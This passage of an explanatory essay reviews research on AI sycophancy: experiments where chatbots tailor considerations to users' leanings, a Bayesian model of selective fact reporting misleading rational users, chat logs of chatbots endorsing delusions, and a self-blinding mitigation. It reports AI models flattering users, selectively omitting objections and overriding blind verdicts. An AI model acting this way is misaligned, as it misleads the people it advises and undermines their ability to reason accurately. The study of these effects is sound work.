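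This directly measures tailored selection, because the same list applied to everyone who did a task. If the chatbot mentioned the hourly rate more often to people leaning towards more jobs, its choice of considerations depended on the user. The table shows how often the ordinary chatbot raised a listed consideration. "Up" means one direction in each task (such as doing more jobs) and "down" means the other.

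| Consideration | User leaning up | User leaning down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours up | 41.0% | 26.9% |
| Favours down | 24.5% | 39.1% |

The chatbot was about 14 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it matched the user's leaning, not 28.7 points as Conlon and Schwardmann report. The percentages in the table, which follow from their own regression, differ by about 14 points in each row, and the 28.7 is the sum of those two gaps (14.1 + 14.6). The smaller gap also fits their other main measure, in which 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning.

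Users may have caused some of this themselves, since someone who wants to do more jobs is likely to bring up the pay. To check, the researchers looked at the chatbot's first reply to the ready-made message, before users had added anything. The combined gap was still 23.4 points. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the combined gap over whole conversations was 58.7 points, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user.

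The ordinary chatbot was fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one raised more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version. They found no clear trend in one-sidedness since 2024, but their study appeared in May 2026, so it doesn't cover the current flagship models.

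### People with opposite leanings made more similar choices

Without a chat, people who leaned up and people who leaned down made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. A chat with the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Each group moved towards the other by a similar amount. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. The gap grew by a marginally significant amount in only one task, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

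With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 smaller than without a chat, which is indistinguishable from no change. Making the chatbot more one-sided therefore removed the chat's moderating effect. But even a chatbot instructed to make people confident in their leaning didn't push their choices further apart.

That instruction changed GPT-5.2's moderating effect more than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's effect fell from 0.18 to 0.09, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.24 to nothing. By default, the newer model was at least as moderating as the older one.

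Conlon and Schwardmann had also described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what they expected. Of these experts, 84.7% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart. Only six of the 249 predicted the actual result, in which the sycophantic chatbot brought choices closer together even though its sycophancy worked against this.

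The size of the effect is less certain than the direction. Three tasks offered only two options, so anyone who moved away from their first leaning could only switch to the other. Any randomness in final choices therefore makes the two groups look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with how sure participants were about the two options, the average reduction in the gap fell from 0.22 to 0.13, which was still significant.

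The result is also weaker for moral questions. In the eight tasks the researchers classed as moral, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07, with a standard error of 0.07, compared with a reduction of 0.16 in the other tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers found no sign that the effect varied by type. But the data don't show that AI advice moderates moral choices, since the true effect on them could easily be zero.

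### Why one-sided advice could still moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the ordinary chatbot still raised enough points that people hadn't thought of. Someone who leans towards doing more counting jobs has probably already considered the pay, so mentioning it again adds little. They may not have considered that they could get tired of counting halfway through. An opposing point is more likely to be new to a person than a supporting one, so it may influence them more.

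To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose a point the user has already thought of moves them by 1, and a new point moves them by 4. Suppose also that every supporting point is familiar and every opposing point is new.

- A chatbot that raises three supporting points and two opposing ones moves the user 3 towards their leaning and 8 away from it, so they end up 5 further from it. Yet 60% of what they heard was on their side.
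- A chatbot that raises four supporting points and one opposing one moves the user 4 in each direction, so they stay where they were. This time 80% was on their side.

These shares are close to those of the two chatbots in the experiment, and the outcomes follow the same pattern.

In one task, three strangers each start with $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 20% before they split it equally. In one of the published conversations, a participant who was leaning towards contributing little talked to the ordinary chatbot. It said that holding back was tempting but that everyone would end up with less if they all thought that way, and it suggested contributing 40–50% as a compromise. It also calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the participant, which is a reason to hold back. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant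 with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that people tend to be ungenerous. It replied that this experience was a valuable guide, and the participant contributed nothing. These are only two people, and they might have made the same choices anyway, but the first conversation shows how a sympathetic reply can still contain a serious objection.

Conlon and Schwardmann mention two other possible reasons. A little flattery may make people more willing to listen to the rest of a reply, and people who know that chatbots flatter may discount the praise.

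The best evidence that participants learned something is that the ordinary chatbot reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. The moderating effect was also larger when participants had got a comprehension question wrong and presumably had more to learn (0.36, compared with 0.19), though this difference could be due to chance.

Other explanations fit less well. If people had moderated their choices because obvious flattery put them off, more flattery should have moderated them more, but it had the opposite effect. If they had benefited from extra time to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks where people took longer, and it wasn't. The share of supporting considerations also predicted people's choices better than ratings of how agreeable or flattering the chatbot was. This was only a correlation, but it suggests the choice of arguments mattered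 more than the tone.

Conlon and Schwardmann also take participants' increased certainty as a sign that the advice was informative, but this evidence is less convincing. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants were more certain that they had made the right choice, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with correct answers and 0.12 in the rest. The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty by more (0.17 and 0.19) while apparently doing less to reduce errors, so feeling more certain is a poor guide to how much a user has learned.

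Participants also said how sure they were about whether the right choice was above or below a fixed midpoint, such as whether to send the stranger more or less than $1.50. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot pushed people with opposite leanings 0.12 standard deviations further apart than they were without a chat, even though it hadn't pushed their choices apart. The ordinary chatbot did not have this effect.

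This is the closest the experiment came to showing entrenchment. However, it compared the chat with no chat at all, rather than with a chat that raised no objections. The encouragement and supporting arguments alone could have raised people's confidence, even if hearing and dismissing objections had no effect.

### Chatbots told to validate political views

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme, but those chatbots had been instructed to agree. The study ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

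In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The model had no special instructions for one group, instructions to validate the user's view on gun control for another, and instructions to question that view for a third. A fourth group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and three other topics.

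*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that validated people's views made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot that questioned people's views made their attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

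Both studies found that ordinary chatbots didn't polarize people, and that chatbots told to take the user's side made people more confident of that side. The studies differ on whether ordinary chatbots moderate people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann found that they did, but report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models.

People's familiarity with the arguments might explain this. Most Americans with a view on gun control have heard the main arguments on both sides, so they have little to learn from a balanced reply. The participants deciding how many counting jobs to do had learned about the task minutes earlier. This would fit the idea that new information is what moderates people. But one study measured political attitudes and the other mostly measured choices with money at stake, and neither varied how familiar the arguments were.

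In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy changes attitudes. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to create versions of the validating and questioning chatbots with and without facts. When the chatbots gave facts, people with a validating one ended up more extreme than people with a questioning one. Without facts, the type of chatbot made no difference to how extreme people became. The researchers conclude that selective facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

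Iyer reports a comparison between chatbots that pulled in opposite directions, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the difference came from supporting facts making people more extreme and how much from opposing facts making them less extreme. Still, both studies suggest that the polarization comes from content rather than tone. If a developer removed the compliments from an assistant's replies but not the bias in its choice of facts, the replies would probably be less pleasant but just as polarizing.

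### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on people who consulted an AI about interpersonal disputes. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to apologize or make amends, than those who got non-sycophantic ones.

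The researchers also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions far more often than other people did. Reports usually give the difference as 49%, which seems to mean percentage points, because The Decoder puts the human rate at 39% and the models' rates 38 to 55 points higher.

Here too, the content of the replies seems to matter most. Iyer explains that the researchers attributed the effect to the sycophantic replies being less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In a quarrel, that point of view is often the main objection to one's own. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* that one of the researchers also said tone had no bearing on the results.

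Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of this study compared sycophantic AI with anti-sycophantic AI rather than with no AI advice. That comparison shows that the kind of advice matters, but not that people would have been better off without any.

### How much agreement users want

If users like being agreed with, developers have a commercial reason to make assistants agreeable, but studies seem to disagree about whether they do. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred validating chatbots to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones more. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants were 13% more likely to say they would use the sycophantic AI again, according to Fortune (2026). But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot, rating the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less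 useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the sycophantic one for a later task, although that difference was only marginally significant.

These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The first two compared an agreeable chatbot with one that was challenging or at least not sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like some agreement but find more than that unhelpful, and the researchers suggest that current models may already be close to the level people like best.

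The participants cared more about which model they were talking to. They rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. GPT-5.2 also moderated users' views at least as much as GPT-4o did under the ordinary instructions, so users didn't seem to mind a chatbot that moved them away from their first leaning.

More worryingly, users in these studies were poor at noticing when an assistant favoured their side, and some penalized an assistant for opposing them. In the political experiments, participants saw validating chatbots as unbiased and challenging ones as highly biased. In the research on personal conflicts, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective, according to Stanford (2026). An assistant that included a few objections the user could easily answer might avoid looking biased in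 either direction. None of the three studies tested this, because they varied how far the chatbot agreed with the user, not which objections it raised.

Researchers at MIT are partway through an experiment on when sycophancy helps people make decisions and when it hurts. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, they distinguish answers that shift towards what the user believes from answers that merely sound flattering or reassuring, and they use both kinds to adjust the AI's replies.

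### New leanings and settled views

Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had formed their leanings a few minutes before the chat. These leanings predicted their choices, but few participants can have had practice defending them. By contrast, most participants in Velez and Liu's second experiment had held their core convictions for years.

This matters because people need time to collect answers to objections. In the invented example, three familiar supporting points and two new opposing ones moved the user 5 away from their leaning. If the user already had answers to both opposing points, and those points had no effect, the same reply would instead move them 3 towards it. The reply would still be just as balanced by the researchers' measure, with 60% of its points on the user's side.

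The reassuring result is therefore most relevant to people who are new to a question. Someone who has just heard of the total view and finds it appealing may not know about the Repugnant Conclusion. An assistant that mostly agreed with them but mentioned it would probably still give them pause. The same reply would not affect the user who accepted the Repugnant Conclusion long ago.

There is weak evidence that chatbots affect people with settled views differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. That observation comes from a qualitative reading of the conversations. Velez and Liu's randomized experiments found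 no such entrenchment in response to civil arguments.

Conlon and Schwardmann didn't measure whether the objections were easy to dismiss. Their method counts every consideration equally, so the tedium of counting is an objection to doing more jobs even for a participant who finds counting relaxing. A typical task had three or four listed considerations on each side, so the rates in the table imply that the ordinary chatbot raised slightly more than one supporting consideration and slightly less than one opposing one per conversation. The choice of objection could matter a great deal in such short chats, because a user who hears only one may or may not be moved by it, depending on which one it is.

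The chatbot also had little information about its users. It had their initial leaning but not their identity or stored conversations. Fu and colleagues found that identity information alone doubled the rate at which models left out one side. Without a record of what participants had already considered, the chatbot had little basis for picking objections they could already answer.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens over months of use, because participants chose immediately after the chat and the researchers didn't follow them up. People who used AI at least weekly were moderated more than those who used it less often (0.26, compared with 0.10). This counts against the idea that regular users are especially easy to polarize, although they may differ from other people in many ways. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week study for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel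 More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but it examined how sycophantic AI affects people's close relationships, not whether it polarizes their views.

Selective advice can preserve a difference between people even while it brings them closer together. This experiment could not measure that effect directly because it had no chatbot that chose considerations without regard to the user's leaning, but its data allow a rough guess. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point of considerations supporting the user's leaning was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. If that relationship held down to an even split, a balanced chatbot would have reduced the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This estimate extends a correlation beyond most of the data behind it, so the true figure could be quite different. If it is roughly right, the ordinary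 chatbot's one-sidedness prevented more than a third of the movement that balanced advice would have produced.

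## A model of a rational user who sees only well-chosen facts

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had one short chat and then made a choice. When someone keeps returning to the same assistant, what they say affects which points they see, and those points affect what they say next. In February 2026, Kartik Chandra and three colleagues published a mathematical model of this loop, which PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50 of simulated users MIT model finds* describes in detail. Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether a user who reasons perfectly could still become convinced of something false, so the user in their model doesn't enjoy flattery, resent criticism or defend old opinions.

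### One round of the conversation

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations, the true answer is that they are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident in each answer. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view. A user who is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
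2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true view and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. The bot reports one of the facts. An impartial bot picks at random, while a selective bot picks the one that best supports the view the user has just stated.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

A fact that favours the false view would turn up 60% of the time if that view were right and 40% of the time if it were wrong, so it multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5. A fact that favours the true view divides those odds by 1.5.

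Suppose the user states the false view. An impartial bot reports a fact that favours this view 40% of the time. A selective bot can report one 64% of the time, because it fails only when both its facts favour the truth, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Such a fact raises the user's confidence in the false view from 50% to 60% with either bot, because the user assumes that the bot is impartial.

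Selection also helps users who state the true view. They hear a supporting fact 84% of the time from the selective bot, compared with 60% from the impartial one. At 50% confidence, the user states each view equally often, so these effects cancel out and both bots report a fact favouring the truth 60% of the time.

Once a user is more than about 71% confident in the false view, they state it so often that most of the selective bot's facts favour it. A user who happens to hear three more facts for the false view than for the true one reaches 77% confidence. From then on, the bot tends to make them more confident in the false view, even though everything it tells them is true.

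### What happened over many rounds

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became more than 99% confident in the false view. To become that confident, the user has to hear 12 more facts for the view than against it. They varied how often the bot tailored its replies to please the user, from never to always, and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

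The model's parameters imply that an impartial bot would mislead the user this badly in at most 0.8% of conversations, through an unlucky run of facts. A bot that always tried to please and could invent facts misled the user this badly in half of conversations. Its reports contained no information about the truth, so the user was as likely to become certain of one view as of the other.

A bot that selected among true facts did less damage than one that invented facts, but it still misled users significantly more often than an impartial bot, even when it selected in only one round out of ten. If it selected in every round, the parameters imply that about 15% of users, who happened to lean the wrong way early on, would eventually become 99% confident in the false view. Most of the others would end up confident in the truth, many of them faster than with an impartial bot.

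Chandra and colleagues chose plausible parameters but had no data to estimate them from, so these percentages aren't forecasts. They report that a user who starts more confident in the truth is misled less often, but that the ranking of the bots stays the same.

Some evidence for the loop comes from real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs from people with delusional beliefs, many of whom thought their chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbots had no influence on the users. These people had already developed delusions, so the logs don't show how often the loop occurs in ordinary conversations.

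### Users who know that the bot selects

The user in the basic model errs only in assuming that the bot is impartial. A user who knows that the bot always selects its facts can correct for this. Suppose they state the false view and the bot reports a fact that favours it. The bot could find such a fact 84% of the time if that view were right and 64% of the time if it were wrong, so the fact should multiply the odds of that view by 1.31 instead of 1.5.

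If the bot reports an opposing fact instead, the user can infer that both of its facts opposed their view. The user should then divide the odds that their view is right by 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). An objection from an assistant that usually takes the user's side therefore deserves more weight than the same objection from an impartial source.

The informed users in Chandra and colleagues' model knew that the bot might be trying to please them, but had to work out how often from its replies. The bot misled them far less often than it misled users who trusted it. According to PPC Land, the vertical axis goes up to 1.5% on the chart for informed users and 60% on the chart for trusting users.

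Bayes' rule explains why the rates are so low. A user who starts at even odds and correctly understands how the bot might behave becomes 99% confident in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. This limit applies to the average over all the bots the user considers possible, so a particular bot can mislead users somewhat more often. A bot that could invent facts misled informed users significantly more often than an impartial one when it tried to please them in 10% to 50% of rounds. Above 60%, the rate fell because users could tell from the bot's constant agreement that it was trying to please them.

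For informed users, the truthful selective bot was more misleading than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect when the facts are true. A bot that invents facts can always agree with the user, while a truthful one sometimes draws two facts that both oppose the user's view and has to report one of them. This happens 36% of the time in the round described above, which makes the bot look more impartial than it is.

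Knowing about the problem also had a drawback. Informed users who faced a bot that mostly invented facts came to distrust it, and their confidence stayed close to 50%. They didn't become certain of a falsehood, but they didn't learn the truth either, so a warning of this kind is better at preventing entrenchment than at preventing existing views from persisting.

Real people may not correct for selection even when they know about it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants in a Bonn laboratory to estimate the average of six numbers between 50 and 150. Each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers on the side they had guessed and withheld most or all of the others. Everyone knew this rule and had passed a test on it.

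In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw the numbers 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate of the average was 110. The average answer was 109.8 in a comparison group that saw the missing numbers in rounded form, and 119.4 among participants who had to infer them. Someone who ignored the missing numbers altogether would have answered 130.

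Some participants corrected almost perfectly for the numbers they couldn't see, while others ignored them. Feedback on earlier tasks didn't help, and more complicated numbers made the neglect worse. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers roughly halved the neglect, so many people had apparently not thought of them. Users of an AI assistant usually get no such reminder and don't know the selection rule, and the objections missing from an answer are much harder to guess than a number below 100.

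### From facts to objections

In Chandra's model, a fact has the same force for every user, so the model has no equivalent of an objection that a particular user can dismiss. The population ethics example, with invented numbers, shows what changes when some objections have more force than others for a particular user. Suppose the user is 70% confident in the total view, which is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. They can answer the Repugnant Conclusion, so it divides their odds by only 1.1. The torment objection would divide their odds by 2.

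| What the user hears and concludes | Odds | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No objection | 2.33 | 70% |
| The torment objection | 1.17 | 54% |
| The Repugnant Conclusion | 2.12 | 68% |
| The Repugnant Conclusion, taken to be the best objection available | 3.18 | 76% |

The difference between 68% and 54% is persistence, even though the user has become a little less confident.

In the last row, the user also treats the weakness of the "best" objection as evidence for their view and multiplies their odds by 1.5. Their confidence rises to 76%, above the 70% they started with, so their view has become entrenched. This happens whenever the inference raises the odds by more than the objection lowers them, which here means by any factor above 1.1.

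The factor of 1.5 could come from a reasonable belief about objections. Suppose the user thinks a false theory has a 60% chance of facing an objection they can't answer, and a true theory a 40% chance. An assistant that always showed its strongest objection would then show one the user can answer 60% of the time if the theory were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Hearing an objection they can answer should therefore multiply the user's odds that the theory is true by 60/40, or 1.5.

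If the assistant instead picks objections because the user can answer them, the correct factor is 1.

A user who is only a little suspicious can still become entrenched. With these numbers, the user's confidence ends up above 70% if they think there is more than about a 38% chance that the assistant chose its strongest objection. A user who thinks the assistant was equally likely to choose the strongest objection or an easy one ends up about 71% confident.

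The extra confidence should disappear if the user later comes across the torment objection, because they would learn that the Repugnant Conclusion wasn't the best objection available. They would then drop the mistaken factor of 1.5 and halve their odds, which would leave them 51% confident. If they forgot where the extra confidence came from and only halved their odds, they would stay at 61%. People often remember a conclusion longer than the reasons for it, so the second outcome seems quite possible.

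### Inferring that no better objection exists

Research on weak evidence suggests that people do reason in this way, though mostly about subjects far from philosophy. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game in which two contestants can see five sticks and a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides on less. Each contestant can show the judge one stick.

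A six-inch stick is slight evidence that the sticks are long. But if the contestant arguing for "longer" chose it, the judge might infer that none of the others is longer, and so treat it as evidence against that contestant's claim.

The 723 participants first said which stick from a sample set they would expect each contestant to show. They then judged the case on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant undecided. About two thirds had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. The weakest kind of evidence backfired with this group. Their average rating after seeing it was 34.7, with higher numbers favouring the contestant. The rest gave an average rating of 50.1, so the weak evidence had essentially no effect on them.

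This matches the prediction that weak evidence backfires only when people expect the strongest. Barnett and colleagues measured that expectation but didn't assign it at random, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention. Their model fitted the answers only slightly better than one in which people hold evidence to a minimum standard and treat anything weaker as evidence for the other side.

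McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, studied a case closer to an assistant's reply. People heard one side of a dispute and then the other. A weak opposing case often made them more confident in the first side, especially if the first side had made a strong case. An assistant that argues well for the total view and then mentions a weak objection presents the two sides in the same order.

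The inference also depends on who is speaking. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, analysed faint praise, such as a reference letter that mentions only a candidate's good manners. The reader concludes that the referee had nothing better to report. Barnett and colleagues note that this conclusion doesn't follow if the referee hardly knows the candidate. An AI assistant seems to have read everything, so a user may assume that it would know of a better objection if there were one.

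Weak evidence can backfire even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) proves that when experiments are published selectively, weak evidence for a hypothesis can lower a perfectly rational observer's confidence in it. If someone could easily have obtained stronger evidence and would have reported it, its absence counts against the hypothesis.

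An assistant defending the total view, however, is more like a contestant in the stick game who wants the judge to choose "longer" but has to reveal a short stick. That contestant would naturally reveal the least damaging one, so a user who saw the assistant as an advocate should conclude very little from a mild objection. But our user asked for the main problem with the view, and people in the experiments on sycophancy often judged agreeable chatbots to be objective. The user may therefore assume that a mild objection is the strongest known. To test whether users assume this, an experimenter could give everyone the same answerable objection and tell only some of them that it was the strongest known.

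### A number puzzle with a chatbot

The closest test of these models on real people is an experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026), which Conlon and Schwardmann cite as evidence that AI can heighten confirmation bias. Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers, in a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 might guess that the numbers go up by two, but the rule in this version was that all the numbers are even.

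A helpful chatbot might respond to that guess with 10, 12, 14. The example fits the hidden rule, so it isn't misleading in itself, but it also fits the guess. Suppose that one in ten even sequences goes up by two. A user who thought the example had been drawn at random from all the sequences that fit the hidden rule would consider it ten times as likely under their guess as under the even-number rule. But if the chatbot chose the example to match the guess, the example would have appeared under either rule, so it shouldn't change the odds. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a rational user who overlooks how the examples were chosen becomes increasingly confident without getting closer to the truth.

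Participants rated how likely their guess was to be right over three rounds of examples. The table shows the results for four groups.

| Examples the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever default GPT chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers, unrelated to the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |

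Default GPT, which wasn't told to agree with anyone, did no better than a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used default GPT. With roughly 100 people in each group, that gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of random examples over disconfirming ones is about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence. The advantage of disconfirming examples over default GPT is about two standard errors, at the edge of statistical significance.

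Uneven dropout is unlikely to account for much of the random examples' success, though it could have exaggerated it if people who found the examples frustrating gave up. Judging from the published statistics, the random-examples group had about 95 members when confidence was compared, while the default GPT group had 105. If 28 of the 95 found the rule, the success rate would still have been 22% even if 30 more people had stayed and none of them had found it.

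This is good evidence of persistence because people who saw examples chosen to fit their guess mostly kept it, while people randomly assigned to see other examples mostly abandoned it. The small rise in confidence among people who used default GPT isn't entrenchment in the strict sense, since the chatbot gave them supporting examples rather than objections they could dismiss.

Conlon and Schwardmann write that their evidence should ease worries about AI as a source of confirming feedback. The results of the two experiments are compatible. Their chatbot favoured the user's side but still raised opposing considerations that many people found informative, whereas an example that fits the user's guess doesn't help them discover that the guess is too narrow. An objection the user can dismiss seems closer to that kind of example.

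The puzzle was abstract and low-stakes, and participants had held their guesses for only a few minutes. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker for deeply held beliefs, because these are harder to change, or stronger, because developers train models especially hard to avoid offending users on political and social topics.

### Other sources, other answers and other kinds of argument

Chandra's simulated user learns about the question only from the bot. Real users also read books and argue with friends, which should make it harder for an assistant to keep a good objection from them. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) includes outside evidence in a related model. A user's belief tends to drift back towards where it would settle without the assistant, while the assistant's agreement pushes it further away. If the push is strong enough,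 the user gets stuck at one extreme, but sufficiently strong outside evidence can free them.

This works less well if the assistant also finds the evidence. When it picks true sources to fit what the user already believes, those sources add to the push toward that belief, and the push grows with the user's trust in cited sources. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all genuine. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several conversations with slightly different leanings and looking for conflicting evidence. For our user, that could mean opening a new chat without memory and hinting that they doubt the total view. If the torment objection appeared only there, they would have good reason to distrust the first answer.

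Other people can help too, if they have heard different objections. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) examines whether a few well-connected people who understand the problem could stop false beliefs from spreading through a social network. In population ethics, one conversation with someone who rejects the total view might bring up the torment objection. But many people don't know anyone like that, and an assistant may be the only source they consult on the subject.

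The model also allows only two answers, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. Population ethics has many competing theories, most of which face serious objections. Learning that the total view has a troubling implication should lower a user's confidence in it by less if every rival has one too. An assistant could exploit this by choosing which rivals to mention, but the model leaves out this form of selection.

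The assumption that facts are random draws that favour the truth 60% of the time is the hardest part of the model to carry over to philosophy. It fairly describes medical studies, each of which might have come out differently. The torment objection isn't a random draw, because it follows from the total view whether the view is true or false, and philosophers disagree about how much it counts against the view. The probabilities in the example describe how far an objection would move our user, but they can't show that the user ought to move that far. If the total view is true, a user whom the torment objection drives down to 54% has moved away from the truth, though they would better understand what accepting the view involves.

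## Choosing objections without knowing what the user believes

A user who suspects that an assistant is fitting its objections to them can open a new chat without memory and ask again. An assistant could also do this itself before answering. User-blind selection would then have three steps:

1. The assistant rewrites the question without the user's opinion, identity or loaded wording. "I accept the Repugnant Conclusion and favour the total view, so what's the main problem with it?" becomes "What are the strongest objections to the total view in population ethics?"
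2. A fresh copy of the model, with no memory of the user, answers the rewritten question by listing objections and ranking them by strength.
3. The original assistant takes the top of that list and explains it to the user. It can use what it knows about the user to explain the objections, but not to drop, replace or reorder them.

The third step keeps much of what makes personalization useful. The assistant could explain the torment objection with a calculation to an economist and with a story to someone who has never read philosophy. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes a similar distinction for ChatGPT's personalization settings, which are meant to change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT custom instructions that implied a user's politics, it offered different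 reasons in its answers on other subjects.

### Why telling a model to ignore the user isn't enough

Leaving the user's opinion in the conversation and telling the model to disregard it would be simpler. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. People are bad at working out what they would have thought if they hadn't known something, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models are any better.

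For one experiment, researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about when to wash up. Each prompt included both sides' accounts in full and asked the model to pick a side in one word. The versions of each dispute differed only in which account the user claimed as their own and which came first, so a model that judged the dispute on its content would side with the same person every time.

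GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, both became more likely to favour a side when the user claimed it. The log-odds of favouring that side rose by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1, enough to turn a 1% chance into a 99% chance, and by 16.1 for Qwen. Most instructions to disregard the user's identity reduced GPT-4.1's bias without removing it. An instruction not to be sycophantic overcorrected, leaving GPT-4.1 biased against the user by 5.9. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 under every instruction.

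A parallel experiment on race and gender helps to explain the failure. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without demographic details. Christian and Mazor then asked them to estimate what they would have decided without those details. This widened the average gap between GPT-4.1's answers and its truly blind ones from 3.9 to 9.2 in log-odds. The gap was still 7.3 when the researchers included a redacted version of the case in the conversation and told the model to consider only that version. Some of these instructions reduced the models' overall preference for particular groups, but none reproduced the blind decisions.

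A fresh copy of the model can give a verdict without being told which party is the user, so it doesn't have to imagine not knowing. Christian and Mazor showed such a copy the two parties labelled only with random letters, then passed its verdict to the model that knew which one was the user. GPT-4.1 adopted the blind verdict 79% of the time, and both models were much less biased than under any of the instructions.

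Some bias remained. GPT-4.1 adopted 83% of the blind verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, and Qwen showed a similar gap (94% and 89%). Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing sycophancy, since the models had an unbiased answer available and overrode it. That may be too strong, because a model could also be weighing the blind verdict against the rest of the conversation, which still biased it towards the user.

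Whatever the cause, the same thing could happen to a list of objections. An assistant that received the torment objection from its blind copy might still drop it or cut it to half a sentence. A developer could prevent the omission by having ordinary software insert the blind list into the answer. Shortening is harder to prevent but easy to check, because the request to the blind copy and its reply are recorded, and a reviewer can compare them with what the user saw.

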